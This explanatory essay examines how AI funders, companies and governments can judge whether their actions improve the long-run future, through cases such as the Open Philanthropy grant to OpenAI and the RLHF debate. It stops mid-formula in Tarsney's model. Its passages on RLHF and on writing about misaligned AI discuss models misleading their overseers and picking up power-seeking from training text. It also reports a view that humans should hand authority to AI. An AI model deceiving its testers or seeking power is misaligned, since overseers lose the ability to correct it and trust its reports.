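# Judging whether an action by an AI company or government improves the long-run future when its effects are hard to foresee

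## What does it mean to raise the odds of a good long-run outcome?

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often try to improve its long-run effects. They write safety rules, pay for research, hold back a product or release one sooner. It is often hard to tell whether such an action helps, and it may leave the world worse off.

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society) at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that he could not tell whether many possible aims would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by favouring countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might help, since quicker economic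 growth may give political rivals more gains to share, or it might hurt by cutting the time for building and testing safeguards.

The sums at stake have grown since then. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the funder's commitments to AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion or more in 2026. One $10 million grant took 12 days from first conversation to approval. The question of whether an action improves the long-run future is more acute for AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, calling this "a calculated bet". Officials face the same question whenever someone asks them to slow AI development or remove obstacles to it, and so does an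 engineer choosing between a job at an AI company and one at a regulator.

### From an action to the long run

The *sign* of an action is positive if its overall effect is good and negative if its overall effect is bad, regardless of size. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action, or the goal it serves, would do good or harm overall. For example, a funder can be sure that a campaign for stricter rules will succeed but unsure whether its overall effect will be good or bad.

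Muehlhauser's doubts concerned *intermediate goals*, such as "slow the spread of advanced chips", which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* explains the idea with examples from global health, where "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" is more specific than saving lives but broader than any one laboratory's work. In late 2022, the think tank sent the survey, which listed 53 possible goals for AI, to 229 people it had reason to think knowledgeable, and 107 replied.

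These goals are meant to influence the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers any AI with effects that large, whatever its capabilities. Muehlhauser pointed out that even a few narrow systems could in theory qualify, if Russia and the United States used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused an unintended nuclear war.

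An effect is a difference between two futures, so judging one requires a *baseline*: what would happen if nobody took the action. An action raises the odds of a good outcome when

P(good outcome, given the action) > P(good outcome, on the baseline).

Many disagreements about AI are about the baseline, meaning what would happen without the action being judged. Anthropic's bet rests on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, in which case it is better to have careful developers at the front. Someone who thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up the whole field is assuming a different baseline, and may conclude that its presence lowers the odds of a good outcome. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a related objection to comparing the building of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to Russian roulette, which implies that not playing is safe.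 Bostrom points out that some 170,000 people already die every day and that other dangerous technologies are on their way, so a better analogy is a patient weighing risky heart surgery.

Between the action and the outcome lies a chain of causes, and a judgement about the sign has to say something about every link:

action → response of other actors → intermediate goal → state of the world when transformative AI arrives → long-run outcome

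Suppose a law requires companies to test powerful AI systems for safety before releasing them. Companies may comply, lobby for exemptions or move their work abroad. Other governments may copy the law or try to attract the companies that dislike it. Those responses determine whether the intermediate goal, that powerful systems undergo testing before release, is met and in which countries. If it is met, the law makes a good long-run outcome more or less likely through the conditions it helps create by the time transformative AI arrives: who leads, how well anyone understands the systems, and how far rival governments trust each other. At any of these steps, the effect can switch from helpful to harmful or the reverse. Muehlhauser's worry about regulation is mostly about how other countries respond, whereas his worry about speed applies even if the push for speed works exactly as planned.

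In some cases, people can check most of the links between an action and its outcome. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the resulting report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law to help the former Soviet states dismantle their stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. Muehlhauser tells the story only to show that governance can have very large effects, but it also shows which links people can check. The record covers every step from the grant to the warheads, but nobody can observe how many of those weapons would otherwise have reached terrorists or hostile states. That gap mattered little because hardly anyone doubted that fewer loose warheads was a good thing. People working on AI governance lack such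 agreement about many of their goals, and they have to judge an action before any of the links has happened.

### What it costs not to know the direction

Funders commonly compare options by *expected value*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Muehlhauser used it to show how doubt about whether a grant will help or harm raises the cost of each unit of expected benefit. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit would have an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. A second $1 million grant might have the same 40% chance of success, but a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value would be 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, even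 though great benefit is twice as likely as great harm.

The price rises nonlinearly with the chance of harm. The table holds the chance of success at 40% and varies the chance of harm. All the figures are illustrative. The rows for 0% and 20% are Muehlhauser's, and the others extend his calculation.

| Chance of −100 units | Expected benefit of the grant | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
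| 10% | 30 units | about $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | no amount buys a unit |

Doubt about the size of the benefit has a different effect. Suppose that success would bring either 50 units or 150, with equal probability, instead of exactly 100 as before. The funder now knows much less about what the grant will achieve, but the average success is still worth 100 units and the grant is still worth 40, so a funder who cares only about averages is no worse off. This is why an organisation that makes long-shot bets, as Open Philanthropy deliberately did, can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that do damage. Open Philanthropy also had a minimum benefit per dollar in mind, so a grant with a positive expected value could still fall short. Muehlhauser reported meeting the problem more often in AI governance than in grants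 for technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want.

None of this, he added, departs from normal cost-benefit analysis. That is true, but cost-benefit analysis needs a probability of harm, and it is not obvious where the 20% would come from. When such numbers are missing or disputed, the situation is called *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the way to value the results. If we know only that the chance of harm is between 5% and 45% (an invented range), the grant's expected value is between +35 and −5 units, so we cannot tell whether it is positive or negative. Muehlhauser responded by funding research into which goals would do more good than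 harm, as part of a search for what people in the field call strategic clarity. Some philosophers suspect that the long-run effects of our actions are too obscure to justify any comparison, a problem they call cluelessness.

### Good by whose standard?

Even with better forecasts, people would disagree about which actions improve the future, because they differ about which outcomes are good. A common standard is survival. Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", that anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule, arguing that many other projects have expected value comparable to that of preventing catastrophe.

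Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. These figures are illustrative, and the essay concedes that quality is probably harder to improve than survival. Still, people who agree on an action's effects can disagree about whether it is good if some judge it by survival and others by expected value. Suppose a treaty that places all advanced AI under one government would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 85% but lower the quality of the surviving futures from 10% to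 9% (these numbers are also invented). The treaty would make survival more likely but reduce the expected value of the future from 8% to 7.65% of the best (0.85 × 9%).

The answer depends just as much on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence cured ageing and held death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, each person's expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 they have otherwise as long as *x* is below roughly 97%.

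Few people would accept a 97% risk on behalf of all future generations, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about a delay if only one of them counts those generations. Suppose both believe, to use illustrative risk figures again, that waiting ten years would cut the risk of annihilation from 20% to 10%, and both use Bostrom's two life expectancies with a constant yearly death rate. Launching now gives a living person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. Under the delay, about 22% of those now alive die before the launch, and the average falls to about 990 years, so the delay does harm for someone who counts only living people. Someone who also counts everyone who might ever be born sees a ten-year wait raise the chance of having a future from 80% to 90%, and will think the delay plainly good. Bostrom does not claim to have settled which of them is right. A note to the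 online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the best timeline overall depends on important factors the paper leaves out.

A good outcome can also include the welfare of beings other than humans. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Michael Dickens (2026) recalls being fairly confident ten years earlier that a superintelligence that followed human values would care about all sentient beings, if those values were thought through carefully enough. Dickens is no longer sure. Anyone who shares that doubt and gives weight to animals, or to digital minds that may one day exist, has to ask whether alignment work itself makes the future better or worse, a question most people in the field treat as settled.

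Whether people keep control also matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI replaces people in one role after another until voters, workers and consumers no longer have any real influence over the economy or the state. This could happen without any machine seizing power. The paper counts the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in its own right, though the same future might count as a success if judged by life-years.

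In November 2026, AI executives argued over whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. The argument for handing over authority is that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing becomes irrational. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute to him the idea of surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that no gain in efficiency or safety would justify a society giving up legitimate government or the right to decide its own course.

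Amodei's sentence states a value, so no track record of good decisions by machines would refute it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that people in the industry expect AI to take over the steering of society because they share an intuition that this is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Inevitability, by contrast with Amodei's value, is a claim about the baseline, and evidence could overturn it. But people who believe it will see little point in any action meant to keep humans in charge, even if they want it to work.

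## How can a well-meant action make things worse?

A well-meant action can fail harmlessly, like a grant for research that leads nowhere. It can also *backfire*, which means it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve or does greater harm elsewhere. The chain of causes between an action and the long-run future can break in several places. Where it breaks matters because the checks that would detect one failure often miss another.

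### Where the chain breaks

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) sorts these failures using a scheme credited to Anni Leskelä. An action's target is the thing it tries to change, such as the probability that AI takes control from people. An action is *outcome-robust* if moving the target in the intended direction would do good overall. It is *implementation-robust* if it actually moves the target that way without disturbing anything else badly enough to outweigh the benefit. In both cases, "robust" means that the argument does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially ways the action could backfire that nobody has thought of yet.

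An action fails on outcome robustness when the outcome it aims for is not actually good. For example, many people want to stop AI with the wrong goals from colonising space so that humans can do so instead. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether human colonisation would be better, because "human" and "misaligned AI" are coarse labels that each cover many different futures.

Implementation robustness can fail because an action worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. For instance, safety research might make AI companies complacent and so make an AI takeover more likely. Robustness can also fail because the action improves that outcome but worsens something more important. Safety work could prevent a takeover but raise the risk of a war between great powers armed with new weapons of mass destruction.

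A simple calculation shows how little it takes to turn a helpful action into a harmful one. Suppose the future can go three ways: AI takes control (worth 10 units), people stay in control (worth 60), or a ruinous war ends civilisation (worth 0). An action's effect is the change it makes in expected value. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| What happens | Chance of AI control | Chance of human control | Chance of war | Value of human control | Effect |
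|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action works as planned | −2 points | +2 points | 0 | 60 | +1.0 |
| The target was not good after all | −2 points | +2 points | 0 | 5 | −0.1 |
| The target moves the wrong way | +1 point | −1 point | 0 | 60 | −0.5 |
| Something else moves too | −2 points | −1 point | +3 points | 60 | −0.8 |

Someone who tracked only the chance of AI control would notice the harm in just one of the three bad rows, the one where that chance goes up. In the other two, the action lowers that chance as intended, just as it does when everything works. DiGiovanni warns that people tend to check one condition and forget the rest. They may confirm that a goal is good without asking whether the project serves it, or confirm that the project serves it and ignore its other effects.

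### When each argument reverses the last

Sometimes a single argument exposes a break like this and overturns a whole plan. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls such an argument a *crucial consideration*. He compares finding one to the experience of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route, working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier reasoning about direction worthless. For someone with a fixed standard of what is good, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Such a subgoal is close to what people in AI governance call an intermediate goal.

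Crucial considerations can also come in a series, each reversing the conclusion of the one before. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Some of the steps in this example go back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
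2. Do not fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival.
3. Fund it, because if the technology is possible someone will build it sooner or later, and irresponsible developers would make the danger greater.
4. Do not add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
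5. Fund it as hard as possible, because nobody prepares seriously until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer to finish, so the period of serious preparation is longer.
6. Oppose the funding, because superintelligence or pervasive surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers of superintelligence. If the world must face all of them eventually, nanotechnology should come later.
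7. Do not oppose the funding, because that would make enemies of the scientists. A small group has little influence on national budgets but might persuade friendly scientists to add safeguards.

Bostrom sees no clear reason why the reversals should stop there, and some philosophers treat reversals like these as evidence that others remain undiscovered.

Much of the switching comes from changes in the baseline. The argument about irresponsible developers changes the baseline from a world without nanotechnology to one in which someone worse has it, without adding any new fact about what the technology can do. The argument about being ahead changes the baseline again, to a world in which the same responsible people build the technology a little later. Bostrom remarks that the same pattern of argument fits other technologies with large benefits and dangers, and people have made nearly all of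 these arguments about AI.

A ladder also makes every argument look decisive, even though some matter more than others. Suppose the benefits are worth +10, the weapons −15, keeping the technology out of irresponsible hands +8 and the lost preparation time −4 (invented figures again). The running total goes from +10 to −5, then +3, then −1. Each new argument reverses the verdict, but the total gets closer to zero. Bostrom accordingly advises in his slides for the talk assuming that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they appear. That is sensible, but it doesn't make the decision much easier, because when the total is close to zero, a small error in any of the figures can change its sign.

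Well-meant actions are more likely to make things worse when they aim at the long-run future than in ordinary plans, because people have less experience to guide them. Bostrom points out that billions of people have tried to live a good life, and the results have taught everyone the basics, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years. He suggests copying chess programs, which cannot calculate to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and then score the position by rough features, such as how many pieces each side has.

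His slides list some "very tentative" features of this kind for the future. He marks progress on controlling AI and a bigger lead for the front-runner in AI as good, and faster progress in AI as bad. He puts a question mark next to economic growth. He gives a plain yes to the growth of effective altruism, a movement to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Members of the movement have since been involved in several of the most disputed episodes in the history of AI.

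### Warnings that helped to create AI companies

People who warned early on that AI could destroy humanity wanted its developers to take care. But their warning also implied that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and some of the people it convinced set out to build AI themselves.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, reports that OpenAI's founders gave safety as a primary concern. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is on record as having been largely motivated by safety. Five of the interviewees thought it was probably bad that these three companies exist, because competition between them may bring powerful AI sooner and tempt developers to cut corners. Daniel Filan said that if people who were very worried about climate change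 had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave said the AI safety community's whole record had quite possibly been harmful.

If they are right, the warnings had the opposite of their intended effect. But the interviews are weak evidence of this. All 17 interviewees already considered AI a possible threat to humanity's survival, and none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential source of early warnings. Only five expressed this view, but the other twelve did not necessarily disagree, because the subject did not come up in every interview. Still, the interviews show that some of the people whose work is at issue seriously doubt whether it did more good than harm.

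Whether the warnings about advanced AI made things worse depends on who would have built it without them. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) looked for organisations outside universities and government that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It named two, OpenAI and DeepMind, and possibly a third, Vicarious. On this evidence, there might have been no such company for years without the warnings. Defenders argue that the same talented people would have built much the same systems at Google or Meta, with less of a safety culture around them. Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively is consistent with both views. It suggests that the field would have moved more slowly without the newcomers, but Google had ample money and could have changed its mind at any time.

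But Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, thought OpenAI's existence might be good overall because its wide release of products such as ChatGPT gave the world experience with AI and brought policymakers into the discussion.

It is too early to judge, even in hindsight, whether founding these companies made things worse. Nobody can observe when powerful AI would have arrived without them. The main benefit defenders claim is more careful behaviour by the developers of the most dangerous systems, which cannot be properly tested until those systems arrive. Whether a safety-minded company should compete at the frontier now is a separate question, since someone could regret that it was founded and still prefer that it stay ahead of its rivals.

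### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, took on oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership, though it also thought the money alone would probably do good.

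The funder reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It considered plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, so being close to an important developer and able to react seemed better than betting on one line of research. The funder also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

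Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI worry less about its aim, a safer OpenAI, than about its side effects. Within weeks of the grant, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, most obviously an endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An endorsement on that scale could draw recruits and public trust to a company that was advancing AI.

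The money may also have mattered. The grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of OpenAI's total expenses in 2017. Those were around $32 million, since the $7.9 million it spent on cloud computing was about a quarter of them.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, defends the grant by giving a different account of what would have happened without it. He puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". Its original funders had promised up to $1 billion. He thinks OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019, when it actually did. In that case the grant may even have slowed things down, though he states this as a hope. Moskovitz also answered the objection that no organisation gives away a board seat unless its alternatives are worse. He replied that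 young organisations routinely offer seats to major backers and give up little by doing so.

The two sides also have no common scale for weighing the harms against the benefits. One defender supposed that the grant had made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. A sceptic replied that a 0.1% acceleration might do more harm than the 5% would do good, but said a decent counterargument could reverse this judgement. Another defender thought the acceleration was far more than 0.001%, and that the people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-run future mattered much more than the money. This defender guessed that those people had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years. Most of them would have joined without the grant, but if it caused even a small share of that acceleration, the effect could outweigh everything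 the $30 million bought directly.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging the benefits. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them, but adds that he is unsure what he can legally share. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, was on the board when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

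A judgement of the grant should not depend entirely on how one chaotic week turned out. Many people took Altman's return as proof that the influence gained through the grant had been worthless, but while the outcome was open, traders on prediction markets thought it plausible that he would stay out. If he had, the same critics might have called the board seat a bargain, or complained that he had founded a less careful rival.

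On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the question "highly debatable". He also argued that the grant should be judged separately, because much of its purpose was to gain a say in OpenAI's early decisions. Karnofsky is one of the few people who know what the board seat achieved, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* introduces him as an employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

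### Training models on human feedback

The next case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies use on a language model already trained to continue text. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that would score well. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to know whether people could train an AI by judging what it does, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as how to judge work that people cannot easily check. RLHF also makes chatbots more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

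Christiano still defends the work. He argues that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He guesses, "wildly" by his own account, that his work in those years sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

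Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, thinks the effect was much larger. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-chosen examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

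The gap narrowed when the two compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano found that reasonable. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was closer to eight to sixteen. Habryka gave extra weight to money aimed directly at human-level AI and to the race between companies.

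In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that alarmed users with hostile and erratic replies. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that companies could not make a viable product without the technique. But Sydney also repeated itself a great deal, and some earlier models trained without RLHF did not. This suggests that Microsoft had simply done the training badly, though it is impossible to tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

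What would have happened without the work matters more here than any of these numbers. Christiano says that somebody was always going to develop RLHF, so his work did little to hasten commercial AI. But if others would have done the work anyway, its benefit to safety also shrinks. Habryka recalled people arguing both that the work would not happen otherwise and that it was harmless because it would happen anyway. Christiano answers that he did the work before it mattered commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start on the next problem, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves by the time they needed it.

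That answer requires the head start to have been useful. Christiano concedes that he expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was off by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on the models of the time, so researchers could have worked on other things and waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

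Others object that RLHF rewards answers that look good to people, even when they are bad, so it may hide problems that would otherwise force companies to look for deeper solutions. Christiano thinks that without RLHF, companies would instead patch the visible faults in cruder ways. He adds that RLHF lets researchers create and study realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers, one of the failures they most need to understand.

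Christiano also disputes that delay would have been good. He argues that if developers avoid making AI useful, people underestimate it for longer, and progress becomes faster and more abrupt once they recognize its potential. He would much rather transformative AI required a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because heavy spending now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. This resembles Drexler's argument for starting nanotechnology early. Habryka and Christiano could therefore agree on exactly how many weeks were lost and still disagree about whether that was bad.

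### Writing about misaligned AI

Language models learn from text that includes essays and stories about AI systems deceiving their makers and seizing power. Alignment researchers wrote some of these as warnings. If a model learns from them how an AI is expected to behave, the warnings help bring about the behavior they were meant to prevent.

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Bernardi argued that today's AI systems get most of their ability from human text, so if one of them comes to seek power, it may have picked up the habit from people. On this view, an essay about treacherous AI might do damage by being in the training data. An older theory, which Bernardi argued does not match how AI has developed, implied that the essay would do no such damage, because a sufficiently capable AI would work out for itself that power is useful for almost any goal, whatever it had read.

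One can test part of this by training two models on text that differs only in how much it discusses misaligned AI, then comparing their behaviour. A difference would show that the mechanism works, but whether the writing helps or harms overall would still depend on what the training data would contain without it. Novels and films were full of murderous machines long before alignment research existed, so removing the researchers' writing might change little. It might also change a good deal, because technical essays describe in detail how an AI could mislead the people testing it. A developer can also filter such text out of the training data or add accounts of AI that behaves well. If developers do so reliably, they can remove the harm while people still benefit from reading the research.

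Staying silent can also do harm. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports Ajeya Cotra's criticism of groups such as MIRI, which withheld findings for fear of helping AI developers or adding to the hype about AI. Work that few outsiders see gets little correction, so it is likely to be worse. Someone who stopped writing about misaligned AI to keep such writing out of training data would lose the same correction. Judging the warnings already published requires knowing both how much they changed models' behaviour and how much of today's safety research they inspired, and comparing two models cannot measure the second.

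### Harm concentrated in a few extreme cases

In the previous section's example of a grant that might do harm, failure did 100 units of harm and success did 100 units of good. The harm from real failures may vary much more in size. Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. The philosophers Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of benefits also support a heavy tail of harms.

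A group that takes on an important project may crowd out someone more capable who would otherwise have noticed the need. If that person would have succeeded, the harm is as large as the benefit the group had hoped for. To use invented numbers, say success is worth 1,000 units and a new group has a 5% chance of succeeding where nobody else would. If it also has a 2% chance of displacing someone who would have succeeded, its expected value is 50 − 20 = 30 units. If the chance of displacement is 6%, the expected value falls to 50 − 60 = −10 units. A more important goal increases the potential benefit and the potential harm by the same proportion, so it doesn't prevent the expected value from being negative.

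Another argument is that the size of a project's effect is often the product of many independent factors, such as how many people it reaches, how strongly it affects each of them, and how long the change lasts. Multiplying such factors tends to produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are much larger than the rest. This is a good reason to expect large differences in size, but it does not by itself show that any of the large effects are bad, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. A heavy tail of harm requires at least one factor that can turn negative while the others stay large, as when a project that reaches an enormous number of people turns out to harm them.

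If they are right, the record of a class of projects can mislead. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 97 do 1 unit of good each, two do 500 units each and one does 2,000 units of harm (these figures are also invented). The 100 projects together do 903 units more harm than good, even though 99 of them help, and someone who examined ten at random would have a 90% chance of missing the harmful one. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that one should judge a class of projects by its worst members as well as its best. They add that preventing someone else's disastrous project may do as much good as running an excellent one.

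For AI safety, this means that a few effects matter much more than the rest. If the early warnings brought forward a dangerous technology by several years, hundreds of useful papers and fellowships might not make up for it. If they instead put more careful people in charge of a technology that was coming anyway, that might do more good than all the papers and fellowships.

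## How far ahead can the effects of an action be predicted?

Judging whether the early warnings about AI did more good than harm requires working out how the world would have gone without them, perhaps for centuries. Many people doubt that anyone can do this. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who thought rationally about consequences would base a choice on a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. If he was right, an AI company deciding whether to release a product might as well ignore the long-run future and consider only the next few years.

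### Why effects might fade

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quotes Moore's remark and tests the doubt behind it. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney grants that the doubt is reasonable. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and their forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, even within the few years that researchers can check. Societies may also behave like the weather, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. And there are few known cases of people correctly predicting what their actions would do centuries later.

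There are two reasons to doubt that we can deliberately improve the long-run future. Our actions may make no lasting difference, because reforms decay or would have happened anyway. Or some actions may make a lasting difference, but we cannot tell which. Tarsney finds the second far more plausible. He imagines a person with ordinary powers who knows the exact chance of every consequence of everything they could do. This person could write a book of instructions for key people and institutions, include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them, and put civilisation on a better course. On this view, people struggle to steer the future more because they lack knowledge than because they lack power.

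It is easy to have a lasting effect if the effect doesn't have to matter. Anyone can bury a corrosion-proof object deep underground and be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years. To make an important and lasting difference, an action has to meet four conditions. The state of the world it aims for must be better than the alternative, the action must make that state more likely, the state must last once it arrives, and the alternative must be one that would also have lasted. People tend to forget the last condition. Suppose a country passes an AI testing law in 2027 that it would otherwise have passed in 2032. The law may stay in force for a century, but the action that led to it made a difference for only five years.

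Longtermists answer this doubt with the idea of *lock-in*, an event after which the world stays in one kind of state for a very long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. If an action prevents a lock-in, or changes which one happens, its effects don't have to withstand a thousand years of political change, because the state itself persists.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney asks how long a difference has to last before it outweighs a reliable benefit today. He compares two ways of giving away $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries, which he estimates would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other pays for research to reduce the risk of human extinction, say from new pathogens. In the simpler version of his model, humanity never leaves the solar system, and the expected value of the research grant is

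EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = T.

- *p* is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.
- *v* is the value of having a civilisation instead of none, per year.
- *t* counts the years after those first thousand, and *T* is the date beyond which the grant can make no difference. Tarsney sets *T* at 500 million years, when the Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable.
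- *r* is the yearly rate of what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, which wipe out the difference the grant made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved. Or, had humans died out, another intelligent species could have evolved and replaced them.

The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by year *t*. If *r* is 1 in 1,000 per year, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. The rate works like a discount rate, but it reflects the chance that the difference has vanished rather than a preference for having good things sooner.

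Tarsney chooses numbers unfavorable to the research grant. He supposes that all of humanity working on nothing but survival for a thousand years would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the roughly 10^16 hours of work available in that time, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. He sets *v* at six billion years of healthy life per year, roughly today's level. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives 0.00012 healthy years for every year the difference lasts. Unless *r* is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/*r*, so if one nullifying event is expected every 100,000 years, the grant is worth 0.00012 × 100,000 = 12 healthy years, compared with 10,000 for the public health grant. The two grants are equal only if *r* is about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years.

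The answer changes if humanity settles other stars. The constant *v* then gives way to a quantity that grows with time:

EV = p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))) × e^(−rt) dt

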